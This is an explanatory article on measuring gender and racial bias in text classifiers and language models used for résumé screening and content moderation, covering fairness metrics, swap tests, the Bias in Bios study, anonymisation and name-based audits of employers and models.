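# Gender and demographic bias in text classifiers and language models used for hiring and content moderation

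## What does it mean for a text classifier to be biased?

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to a category, such as "surgeon" or "toxic". Employers use classifiers to sort job applications, and social media companies use them to find posts that break their rules. People call a classifier biased when its output changes with gender, race, religion or another group attribute that should make no difference to the task, or when it makes more mistakes about one group than about another. A classifier can have either fault without the other.

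Two early studies measured bias in different ways, one in a task relevant to hiring and the other in content moderation. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from online biographies and compared how often they were right for women and for men. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, measured how much a classifier's toxicity score for a comment changed when one identity word, such as "gay" or "straight", replaced another.

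### How text becomes a prediction

Every classifier begins by turning text into numbers. The simplest way is a *bag of words*, a list with one place for each word in the vocabulary, holding 1 if the word occurs in the text and 0 if it does not (some versions hold counts). Logistic regression, a statistical method, then learns a weight for each word from labelled examples. In a classifier for occupations, "incision" might raise the probability of "surgeon" and "choir" might lower it. The program adds up the weights of the words in the text, ignoring their order, and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers still like these models because anyone can look up the weight given to a word such as "she".

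A bag of words represents "nurse" and "nursing" as no more alike than "nurse" and "granite". *Word embeddings* instead represent each word as a list of numbers, computed from the words that tend to surround it in a very large body of text, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. De-Arteaga and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the words in each biography and fed the average to a logistic regression. They also trained a neural network that processed the words in sequence, in both directions, and learned which ones to weight heavily.

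A *pretrained language model* goes further and represents each word based on the words around it. Developers take a model such as BERT, which has already learned from a large body of general text, and *fine-tune* it by training it a little more on labelled examples of the task. Modern résumé screeners use variants of BERT to parse résumés and match them to jobs, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026).

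A developer can also skip the labelled examples and give a large language model the résumé with an instruction such as "Does this applicant meet the requirements? Answer yes or no". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the developer can use either the printed answer or the probability of "yes" as a score. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) proposes a ranking method that needs only one token from the model, for new or little-used recruiting products that lack the past data an ordinary ranking model needs.

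If a classifier produces a score R, someone has to choose a threshold t, and the output is "yes" when R > t. Lowering t accepts more suitable cases but also more unsuitable ones. A measured bias therefore usually applies to a model at a particular threshold, and may be smaller or larger at another.

### Where the programs sit

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) separates several tasks that are all called "screening" in hiring. A system may search a large pool for people worth considering, filter out those who miss a stated requirement, rank the rest, or judge one application against the criteria for the job. Errors in the early stages limit the later ones, because even a perfect ranking cannot help a qualified person whom the search missed.

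Over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). Not all of these algorithms process text; the vendor studied in that paper scores people on computer games. In the UK, the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from over 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*. Its *Key findings* say the employers tended to automate early, before any direct human contact, for tasks such as scoring and ranking CVs. Some also began with yes/no "kill questions", for instance on the right to work in the UK, which need no classifier. General-purpose language models are now used too, both by single recruiters for one-off decisions and inside large recruitment pipelines, according to *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026).

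Content moderation involves flagging a post and deciding what to do about it, and platforms can automate each step separately. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to file a record of each moderation decision in a public database, using a form with separate fields for automated detection and automated decisions (*When Transparency Falls Short*, 2026). Eight platforms filed about 630 million records for the second half of 2025, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). These records need careful reading, because earlier research cited in that paper found that X, Facebook and Instagram disclosed heavy use of fully automated moderation in their own reports but not in their database records.

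In the EU, TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and 97.6% of those decisions later proved accurate, according to company figures reported in Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The total includes videos, livestreams and advertisements as well as comments, so text classifiers account for only part of it. TikTok was also piloting large language models for moderation, according to its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report*.

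### Comparing groups

Suppose an employer receives applications from 100 men and 100 women, and somebody knows for certain which applicants could do the job. A screener recommends 80 applicants.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 40 |
| Qualified and recommended | 40 | 24 |
| Unqualified and recommended | 10 | 6 |
| All recommended | 50 | 30 |

Y is 1 for an applicant who is qualified and 0 for one who is not. Ŷ is 1 for an applicant the screener recommends, and G is the applicant's group. P(A | B) is the share of cases with B that also have A.

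- True positive rate: TPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g). For men it is 40/50 = 0.80 and for women 24/40 = 0.60, so the TPR gender gap, women minus men, is −0.20.
- False positive rate: FPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g). For men it is 10/50 = 0.20 and for women 6/60 = 0.10.
- Selection rate: s = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g). For men it is 50/100 = 0.50 and for women 30/100 = 0.30.
- Impact ratio: a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For women it is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60.

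*Demographic parity* holds when the selection rates are equal: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = men). *Equality of odds*, from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), holds when the groups have the same TPR and FPR: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = men), for y = 1 and for y = 0. A weaker criterion from the same paper, *equal opportunity*, requires only the same TPR. The invented screener fails all three. Its ratio of selection rates is also below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for spotting possible discrimination in selection. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) treats demographic parity as a stronger form of that rule, because parity requires a ratio of exactly 1.

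Small samples can produce lopsided ratios by luck, so Bommasani and colleagues also require a significance test. With p for the overall selection rate (here 0.40) and n for the size of each group, the test statistic is

z = (s_women − s_men) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n_women + 1/n_men) ) = −0.20 / √(0.24 × 0.02) ≈ −2.89.

That lies well outside the conventional limits of ±1.96, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

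The criteria can conflict even over a flawless screener. Had it recommended exactly the 50 qualified men and the 40 qualified women, both groups would have a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, and equality of odds would hold. The selection rates would still be 0.50 and 0.40. Demographic parity would fail, and the impact ratio would land exactly on 0.80. The arithmetic behind this is short. If b is the share of a group that is qualified, then

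s = TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b).

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates (b), their selection rates must differ, unless TPR equals FPR and the screener is no better than chance. More generally, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, cite proofs that several common group measures cannot all be equal across groups at once unless the groups have the same distribution of outcomes.

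Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason, and also because an employer could satisfy it by recommending 40 qualified men and 40 women chosen at random, of whom only about 16 would be qualified. The main argument in its favour is that developers don't have the true Y. Their labels come from past hiring or from recruiters' ratings, and Zhao and Wei warn that recruiters disagree and that their judgements may reflect historical inequities. If earlier recruiters underrated women, a classifier that reproduces their labels perfectly will show no TPR gap, but its selection rates for men and women will still differ.

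Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a classifier is biased. TikTok's 97.6% is the share of automated decisions that were right, but it doesn't show whose posts make up the other 2.4%.

### Changing only the group signal

The counterfactual test, or swap test, works on the text instead. The tester changes only the signal of group membership, runs the classifier f on the original x and the altered copy x′, and compares the outputs. Garg and colleagues call a classifier counterfactually fair if

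|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text and every permitted alteration, where ε is a small tolerance. The average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over a set of texts gives a single number, and their CTF gap is this average for swaps of identity words. Suppose the employer reruns the 200 applications with names and pronouns changed to the other gender, and 12 recommendations flip. The average gap is 12/200 = 0.06. The tester never had to know who was qualified, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

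Replacing "she" with "he" in a biography is a limited test of bias because it doesn't turn a woman's career into a man's. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the swap shows only what a classifier would predict if the biography used the other gender's words. To show what it would predict if the person were of the other gender, everything correlated with gender would have to change too.

A swap test and a comparison of error rates can give opposite results for the same program. Suppose a smaller pool has 20 men and 20 women, half of each qualified, and a screener ignores names and pronouns and recommends anyone whose CV contains the word "led". Eight of the qualified men use the word, but only four of the qualified women do, because the other six wrote "coordinated". No unqualified applicant uses it. Swapping names and pronouns changes nothing, so the swap gap is 0, yet the TPR is 0.8 for men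 and 0.4 for women.

Now suppose that all the qualified men learned the work in the army, all the qualified women learned it in retail, and the unqualified have neither background. Another screener recommends a CV that contains "he" and "army", or "she" and "retail". It accepts all the qualified applicants and no others, so the TPR is 1 and the FPR is 0 for both groups. Swapping the pronouns makes it reject all 20 qualified people, an average gap of 20/40 = 0.5. It would likewise reject a woman who had learned the work in the army. Garg and colleagues explain that if two groups appear only in separate contexts, a model can be right about every case in the data and still be wrong about every swapped one.

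Real classifiers show the same split in milder form. Chen and colleagues trained a bag-of-words model on the biographies from *Bias in Bios* and set the weights of all listed gender words to zero. This necessarily eliminated the swap gap, but a TPR gap remained for most occupations. When they fine-tuned two pretrained models on the same task, the swap gap was closer to zero than the group gap for nearly every occupation. For a few occupations, such as DJ and pastor, the classifier favoured women by one measure and men by the other.

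### When the attribute should not matter

No formula can decide which attributes are irrelevant. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many called a behaviour biased without explaining why it was harmful, or to whom. The paper argues that calling a behaviour biased is a value judgement, which researchers should defend openly.

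For hiring, the core of that judgement has wide support. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) hold that in a just world, factors such as race, gender, religion and age would be irrelevant to who gets opportunities. Changing the first name on a CV should therefore not change the result. Career breaks and specialisms are harder to judge, because they can correlate with gender and also carry information about the work. Statistics on outcomes cannot resolve such cases. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations can have the same joint distribution of group, label and prediction even when their causes differ and some intuitively seem fairer than others.

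Moderation also has disputed cases. Garg and colleagues compare "That's so gay" with "That's so straight". Internet users often use "gay" as an insult but rarely use "straight" as one, so requiring equal scores could leave the more vulnerable group less protected. They call such pairs asymmetric, and focus their analysis on comments that human raters marked as non-toxic, where they expect fewer asymmetric pairs.

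### Whose group, and what kind of harm

A text can be connected to a demographic group in three ways. The person being judged may belong to the group, as when a reference letter describes an applicant. The text may mention the group, as in a post about a gay cousin's wedding. Or the writer may belong to the group, which can show in dialect even when no word names it. The writer of a CV is normally the person being judged, unlike the writer of a reference letter. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) makes a related distinction for gender in conversation, between the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the speaker, and argues that lists of gendered words conflate them. To test for bias, a tester can swap a name on a CV or an identity word in a post, but cannot change a dialect by swapping one word because it is spread through the whole text.

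Blodgett and colleagues use an established distinction between *allocational* harm, where a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities such as jobs, and *representational* harm, where it portrays a group less favourably, demeans it or fails to acknowledge that it exists. A screener that passes over qualified women causes allocational harm. A filter that treats "gay" as an insult demeans gay people, and if it also deletes their posts, it takes away their audience. Corvi and colleagues, writing about systems that generate text, say representational harm lies in entrenching social hierarchies, which can happen before anyone loses a job or has a post removed.

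Researchers have often cited one kind of harm as their motive while studying the other. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues read, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on stereotypes in word embeddings were especially likely to cite effects on systems that use the embeddings, such as résumé filters, without measuring those effects.

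## Does deleting names and pronouns stop a classifier from using gender?

An employer who finds that a screener reacts to "she" can easily delete that word and the applicant's name before the screener runs. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare this to orchestras holding auditions behind a curtain. They note that the curtain is not quite enough, because the sound of a candidate's shoes can reveal her gender, so orchestras often also roll out a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off. *Bias in Bios* tested whether a text still reveals gender after names and pronouns are removed, and whether an occupation classifier still performs better for one gender than for the other.

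### The Bias in Bios experiment

The data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers searched sixteen of its crawls, from 2014 to 2018, for English lines that open with a name and a job title, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse" (their invented example). They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 biographies. The occupations range in size from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors. The median biography is 72 tokens long.

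The opening sentence of each biography contained the correct answer, so the researchers removed it before giving the text to the classifier. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. They trained on 65% of the biographies, kept 10% for validation and tested on the remaining 99,335.

They built three classifiers: a logistic regression on a bag of words, another on averaged word embeddings, and a neural network. They trained each one twice, once on the full text and once on *scrubbed* text, from which they had deleted the person's first name and eleven words: he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, mr, mrs and ms. Words such as "husband" and "mother" stayed in.

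| | Bag of words | Word embeddings | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between TPR gender gap and share of women, full text | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| The same correlation, scrubbed text | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Predictions that change when gender words are swapped | 5.5% | 12.2% | 4.6% |
| Accuracy at predicting gender from scrubbed text | 65.5% | – | 68.2% |

The correlations are calculated across the 28 occupations. A value near 1 means that the larger the share of women in an occupation, the higher the true positive rate for women relative to men. On full text, the classifiers tended to miss women in mostly male occupations and men in mostly female ones.

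A classifier trained to maximize accuracy will learn this pattern. Suppose a biography fits a surgeon and a physician equally well, the two occupations are equally common, and women are 15% of surgeons and 50% of physicians. If the text contains "she", the odds of surgeon to physician are 15 to 50, so the probability of surgeon is 23%. If it contains "he", the odds are 85 to 50, and the probability is 63%. A classifier that picks the more likely label will call the woman a physician and the man a surgeon, even though the evidence about their work is identical.

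Scrubbing removes that clue. In this experiment, it narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly unchanged, but the correlations only fell to between 0.71 and 0.74. The correlations don't measure the size of the gaps, since a correlation of 0.74 would stay the same if every gap shrank to a tenth of its size. But De-Arteaga and colleagues also report that the gap remained very large for some occupations.

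To test the classifiers trained on full text, the researchers removed first names from the test biographies, swapped the remaining gendered words, and counted how many predictions changed. The embedding classifier changed its prediction for about one biography in eight. Many of the changes matched familiar gender stereotypes. The bag-of-words classifier mislabeled some rappers as models and some surgeons as physicians when the text used "she", but labeled them correctly when the words were male. It also mislabeled some paralegals as attorneys and some interior designers as architects when the text used "he".

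The last row of the table shows a direct test of the scrubbing. If scrubbing removed all trace of gender, women's and men's biographies within an occupation would look alike, the true positive rates would be equal, and nobody could guess a person's gender better than chance. The researchers took biographies of 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of the 21 occupations that had enough of both, and trained new classifiers to predict gender from the scrubbed text. Knowing the occupation was no help because each had equal numbers of women and men, but the classifiers were still right about two-thirds of the time.

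That is well above chance but well short of certainty. It shows that information about gender remains in the text, but not whether the occupation classifier uses it.

### How a gap compounds

A gap in true positive rates changes who reaches the recruiter. Take an occupation in which women are a share π. The classifier finds a fraction TPR_w of the women and TPR_m of the men. By Bayes' theorem, the share of women among the people it correctly finds is

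π′ = π × TPR_w / (π × TPR_w + (1 − π) × TPR_m).

The men's share, 1 − π′, has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other leaves

π′ / (1 − π′) = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR_w / TPR_m].

The classifier multiplies the odds that a person in the pool is a woman by the ratio of the two rates, so the share of women falls if that ratio is below 1. De-Arteaga and colleagues state this as a theorem for a gender that is already in the minority, and say that the classifier then *compounds* the imbalance.

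Surgeons are their main example. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, and the bag-of-words classifier trained on full text recognised 54.5% of them, against 71% of the men. Then

π′ = 0.146 × 0.545 / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.0796 / 0.6859 ≈ 0.116,

so women were 11.6% of the surgeons correctly found. The calculation leaves out people whom the classifier wrongly labelled as surgeons. They would reach the recruiter too, and could move the share either way.

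This difference of three percentage points can compound. If the surgeons the classifier found in one round became the pool for the next, and the two rates stayed fixed, each round would multiply the ratio of women to men by 0.545/0.71, or about 0.77. Women would make up about 4.4% of the pool after five rounds and 1.2% after ten.

The simulation in the paper also runs for ten rounds, but it lets the gap change. The researchers fitted a straight line to the neural network's results to predict the gap in an occupation from its share of women. They used this line to update the gap each round. Since the line slopes upwards, the gap widens as women become scarcer, and the decline tends to speed up. They also show a band of outcomes for each starting share, because a gap of −0.2 could mean rates of 0.6 and 0.8 or of 0.7 and 0.9, and these pairs shrink the pool at different speeds.

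The printed formula for this simulation contains what looks like a sign error. The update needs the men's rate, and the paper writes it as TPR_w + Gap. Earlier it defines the gap for women as TPR_w − TPR_m, which makes the men's rate TPR_w − Gap. With the correct sign,

π(t+1) = π(t) × TPR_w / (π(t) × TPR_w + (1 − π(t)) × (TPR_w − Gap)).

For surgeons, the plus sign would give men a rate of 0.38 and raise the share of women to 19.7%, which contradicts both the theorem and the paper's reported declines. The mistake is therefore probably in the typesetting, not the simulation.

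A more serious reservation is about what counts as a "round". Running the same classifier again on the surgeons it has already found would change nothing, because it would find all of them again. The shrinkage repeats only if later classifiers make different mistakes at similar rates, or if hiring decisions change who holds the job later and so what the next classifier learns. De-Arteaga and colleagues have the second process in mind, which they compare to the "leaky pipeline". But their model has no new entrants, and it uses a line drawn across 28 occupations to forecast how one occupation changes over time. It shows how the shrinkage could compound, but it is a poor guide to how fast any real profession would change.

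The authors also make a moral argument from the theorem. They use the idea of compounding injustice from political philosophy, which holds that people have a duty not to harm others by acting on, and adding to, the effects of earlier wrongs. If women are scarce among surgeons because of past discrimination, a classifier that correctly identifies a smaller share of them *because* they are scarce may compound that injustice. The argument depends on the history of discrimination as well as the numbers.

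### Looking for the proxies

The researchers could use the neural network to look for words that stand in for the deleted ones. For each word, the network computes a list of numbers that reflects the word and those around it, and assigns the list an *attention weight*. The weights in a biography add up to 1, and the network makes its prediction from the weighted sum of the lists. On a passage about Bill Gates, for instance, it gave large weights to "software" and "architect" and predicted "software engineer".

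De-Arteaga and colleagues added up the weight that their network for guessing gender from scrubbed text gave to each word across the test biographies. "Women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" consistently had the highest totals. They then compared the weights that two occupation classifiers, one trained on full text and one on scrubbed text, gave to these words. The classifier trained on scrubbed text gave "women" more weight in every occupation. It also gave more weight to "husband" and "wife", but the increase was smaller. They concluded that the classifier uses proxies when it has no explicit gender words.

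In an appendix, the researchers tested the network trained on scrubbed text, which did not contain "she", on biographies with the word left in. It gave "she" much more weight than the network trained on unscrubbed text did. The researchers attribute this to the word embeddings, which come from general web text and carry information about words missing from the training data. So if an employer trains a classifier on scrubbed text and later lets a pronoun through, the classifier might give that pronoun more weight than if the text had never been scrubbed.

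These attention weights are suggestive, but they are weak evidence about causes. A large weight on "women" means that the word contributed a lot to the sum, but doesn't show which occupation it favoured. Some of that contribution may come from neighbouring words, because each word's numbers also reflect the words around it. The weights have to add up to 1, so deleting "she" and "her" frees some weight for the remaining words, and "women" would gain a little even if the network had learned nothing new about it. The word may also describe the job, as when a physician's biography mentions women because they are her patients. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the network gave weight to "women" even in occupations with little or no gap, so using gender information doesn't always produce a gap.

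A better test is to delete the suspected proxies and measure the gap again. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) did this with BERT in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*. They started with biographies without pronouns and searched BERT's vocabulary for words that were common in the biographies and had embeddings close to "he" or "she". They checked by hand that the words were related to gender, deleted the top 75, and fine-tuned the model again. The ratio of women's true positive rate to men's moved closer to 1 in every occupation.

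So at least part of the gap that remains after deleting names and pronouns comes from specific words that someone can find and remove. It is harder to tell how much, because a list of 75 words close to "he" and "she" may include some that carry information about the work.

### Other explanations for the remaining gap

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two explanations for the differences that remain after scrubbing. Women and men may describe the same work differently, or they may do different work within the same occupation. If women surgeons are more likely to teach, for example, and their texts are more often about teaching, a classifier will mistake more of them for professors without having learned anything about gender. The gap would still be real, and it would still harm a surgeon whom the recruiter never sees, but the classifier would not be using gender. The remedy would also differ,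 because an employer can delete "husband" from an application without losing relevant information but can't do the same with a specialism.

The biographies have other limits as evidence about hiring. They are brief and in the third person, nobody submitted them for a job, and a colleague or publicist may have written some of them. The authors acknowledge that reading gender from "he" and "she" also leaves out everyone who uses neither.

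Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) answered some of these doubts using real résumés in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*. They obtained 709,000 résumés from eight US technology firms, along with each applicant's self-reported gender and whether the firm had called them back. To control for differences in the work itself, they paired each man's résumé, where they could, with that of a woman who had the same degree and field of study, similar skills, and experience within two years of his, which gave them 174,000 pairs. They then trained models to predict gender and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen man's résumé as more male than a randomly chosen woman's. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

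A model based on word counts scored 0.85 on the matched résumés when nothing was deleted. Removing names, email addresses and web links lowered the score to 0.78, and removing words such as "waitress" and "fraternity" lowered it to 0.75. Removing hobbies as well made no further difference. On the same stripped text, BigBird, a pretrained language model for long documents, scored 0.82. When Parasurama and Sedoc compared only people who had applied for the same job, the word-count model still scored 0.72 and BigBird 0.80. These résumés therefore contained clues to gender even among applicants with similar backgrounds, and the more capable model predicted it better.

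Some of the words that indicated gender are unsurprising: "ballet" and "receptionist" for women, "forklift" and "sergeant" for men. "Grace" and "hopper" also indicated women, presumably because of the Grace Hopper conference for women in computing. Others, such as "collaboratively" for women and "aggressively" for men, are stylistic, and a typical list of gendered words would not include them.

Parasurama and Sedoc kept deleting words, starting with those that best predicted gender. They also trained a screener to predict callbacks and tested it on the same shortened résumés. The gender model's score fell to about 0.70 before the screener got any worse. After 40,000 features had been deleted, the gender score was 0.54, close to chance, but the screener was useless. The 0.54 may understate how much gender information remained, because they did not retrain the gender model after each deletion,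 and a model trained on the shortened text might have found clues that the old one missed. They also judged the screener by how well it matched past callbacks, so if those callbacks favoured men, some of the performance it lost was agreement with that bias.

In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) held people's work constant, which matching on skills and experience can never fully do. They took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company and asked several language models to write a résumé for each profile under 40 different names, half of them women's, which made 1,200 résumés per model. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered German nouns, for example changing "Beraterin" (a female consultant) to "Berater". When a simple word-frequency classifier guessed whether each résumé had been written under a woman's name, it was still right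 83% of the time for ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini), 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.

Most of the gender signal came from which German word the models used for "specialist". All three used the neutral "Fachkraft" more often when the applicant had a woman's name. For men, ChatGPT tended to use "Fachmann" and Gemini "Profi". These words don't indicate ability, and the applicants' qualifications were identical, so the signal came from the models. The same test could barely distinguish German from Turkish names, with 50% to 52% accuracy for these models.

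This gives employers a new reason to doubt that anonymising works, now that many applicants write their résumés with a language model. Leininger and colleagues suggest leaving the name out of the prompt, which may be a simple remedy. They also warn that being able to recover gender from a résumé is not in itself evidence of biased hiring. A screener would need some reason to treat "Fachkraft" as a good or bad sign, such as training data in which recruiters had favoured men. Their sample was small, with 30 profiles and one prompt, and it provides little evidence about résumés that people write or revise themselves.

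### Pretrained language models on the same biographies

The 2019 classifiers learned almost everything about occupations from the biographies. A pretrained model has much more background knowledge, which could help it recognise a surgeon whatever her pronoun, or could add stereotypes. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the biographies. The correlation between the TPR gap and the share of women was 0.76 on ordinary text and 0.70 after scrubbing, which they describe as covering "husband" and "wife" as well as pronouns. These figures are close to those from 2019, though the test data differed in having equal numbers of women and men in each occupation.

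They also measured how easily a second program could extract gender from the model's internal representation of a biography. Scrubbing cut the score from 4.12 to 1.70 (higher means easier extraction). The representation therefore contained much less information about gender, but the model's errors followed the gender balance of occupations almost as closely as before. This fits the suspicion that some of the gap is related to differences in the work people describe. It could also mean that the little gender information left was enough to produce the same pattern of errors.

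Studies disagree on whether balancing the training data closes the gap, as it should if the imbalance causes it. Baksi and colleagues discarded biographies until "he" and "she" were more evenly represented in each occupation, and found no change in BERT's bias. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports that simple changes to how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data are ineffective once a model has been pretrained. But when Orgad and colleagues took much the same step as Baksi, the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.32. They then retrained only the final layer, which turns the model's representation into an occupation, and the correlation rose back to 0.70. They call such a repair superficial because the bias was still available inside the model. Other researchers have tried to erase gender from the representation itself.

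A large language model can do the same task from a prompt, with no fine-tuning. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) gives results for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, on a reduced version of the dataset. Before debiasing, the model was right about 76.4% of the women and 69.2% of the men. The differences within individual occupations were typically much larger, with a typical TPR gap (the root mean square over all occupations) of 28.5 percentage points. Some of these gaps favoured women and others favoured men, so they largely cancelled out in the totals. Some of the 28.5 points may be noise, because a reduced dataset leaves few biographies in the rarer occupations.

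Training a language model on its own output can create a feedback loop like the one De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 of the biographies, had it write new ones, trained it on those, and repeated the cycle five times. They measured bias with a score based on the squared TPR gaps. When the model continued from the first 30 tokens of real biographies, the score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The gap for nurses moved further in women's favour and the gap for professors further in men's, so the loop strengthened existing associations.

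The other runs were less consistent. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the score rose to 18.8 in the second round and fell to 13.5 by the fifth, while accuracy dropped from 80% to 72%. In a variant where each round started again from the same model, the score went from 17.4 to 14.2 to 18.3 in consecutive rounds. These swings are nearly as large as the effect. The model also has only half a billion parameters, so it may not behave like the far larger ones in commercial use. The loop differs from the one in 2019 because the model changed the text it learned from, rather than who was in the pool of candidates.

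Kher, Do and colleagues made the widest recent comparison in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (October 2026). They gave 30,000 of the test biographies to 16 open models with between 0.36 and 9 billion parameters, and made each model choose from the list of 28 occupations. The most accurate, Gemma2-9B, was right 74.6% of the time. They measured fairness by comparing the distribution of occupations each model predicted for women with the distribution it predicted for men. For Gemma2-9B the difference was 23.5%, meaning that about that share of the women would need a different prediction for the two distributions to match. The difference was between 20.7% and 28.7% for fifteen of the models, and 13.3% for the other, which got fewer than three in ten biographies right.

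These percentages measure a form of demographic parity, not TPR gaps. Women and men in the dataset have different mixes of occupations, so even a classifier that made no errors would score above zero, while one that predicted "professor" for everyone would score zero. Testing whether current models still miss female surgeons more often than male surgeons would require splitting the same 16 sets of predictions by true occupation.

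## Do language models rate identical résumés differently when the name changes?

Most of the biographies and résumés discussed so far came from real people, so the effect of a name or pronoun was hard to separate from everything else that differs between women's and men's careers. A *correspondence audit* isolates the effect of the name. Researchers write applications, assign names to them at random, send them to employers and count the replies. Because the assignment is random, any difference in replies too large to be explained by chance must come from the names. Economists used this method on human recruiters long before anyone tried it on a language model, and their results are the usual benchmark for the newer audits.

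### The human baseline

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002. The jobs were in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They searched Massachusetts birth certificates for first names that were much more common among either white or Black babies, asked people in public places in Chicago which group each name suggested, and dropped names that people linked to the wrong group. Most advertisements got four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé had a typically white name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and the other a typically Black name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones.

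Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, based on 2,435 résumés in each group. An applicant therefore had to send about 10 résumés to get a callback under a white-sounding name and about 15 under a Black-sounding one. The researchers estimated that a white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience would. Stronger résumés raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% under white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% under Black-sounding names.

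Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger experiment for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sending 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. They aimed for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and eight applications per job. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

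On average, employers contacted men and women equally often, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gender gap in contact rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

A name can suggest social class as well as race, so employers who respond differently to different names may be reacting to class. Kline and colleagues compared employers' responses to individual first names within each combination of race and sex and found no significant differences, which suggests that employers were responding mainly to the race and gender that the names conveyed.

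### From employers to models

To audit a model, a researcher gives it a job description and an application and asks for a score or a decision. Because the model keeps no memory between separate requests, the researcher can submit exactly the same résumé under two names. In this swap test, any difference within a pair comes from either the name or randomness in the model's output. This is harder to do with employers, who would notice the duplicate, so experiments on them have to compare different résumés and rely on random assignment to even out the differences.

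The method's limits also apply to model audits. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that a callback is not a job offer, and that many Black Americans don't have distinctively Black names. A model audit is even further removed from hiring outcomes, since it records a model's response to a researcher's prompt, and an employer might use a different prompt or ignore the response. Like any swap test, it also misses bias against words it doesn't change.

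### The audits of 2024

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which convert a whole document into a list of numbers. All three derive from Mistral-7B, an open model. A search tool based on such a model ranks résumés by *cosine similarity*, which measures how closely the numbers for a résumé r match those for a job description d. If each list is scaled to length 1, this is simply

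sim(r, d) = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₙdₙ,

and a higher value means a better match.

The researchers used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put a name at the top of each résumé, combining one of 120 first names with the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés most similar to it and tested whether each group made up an equal share of the selection. They ran 27 tests for race and 27 for gender, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations.

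White-associated names were significantly ahead in 85.1% of the race tests, and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names were ahead in 51.9% of the gender tests and women's in 11.1%. These percentages measure how often a gap was statistically significant, not how large it was.

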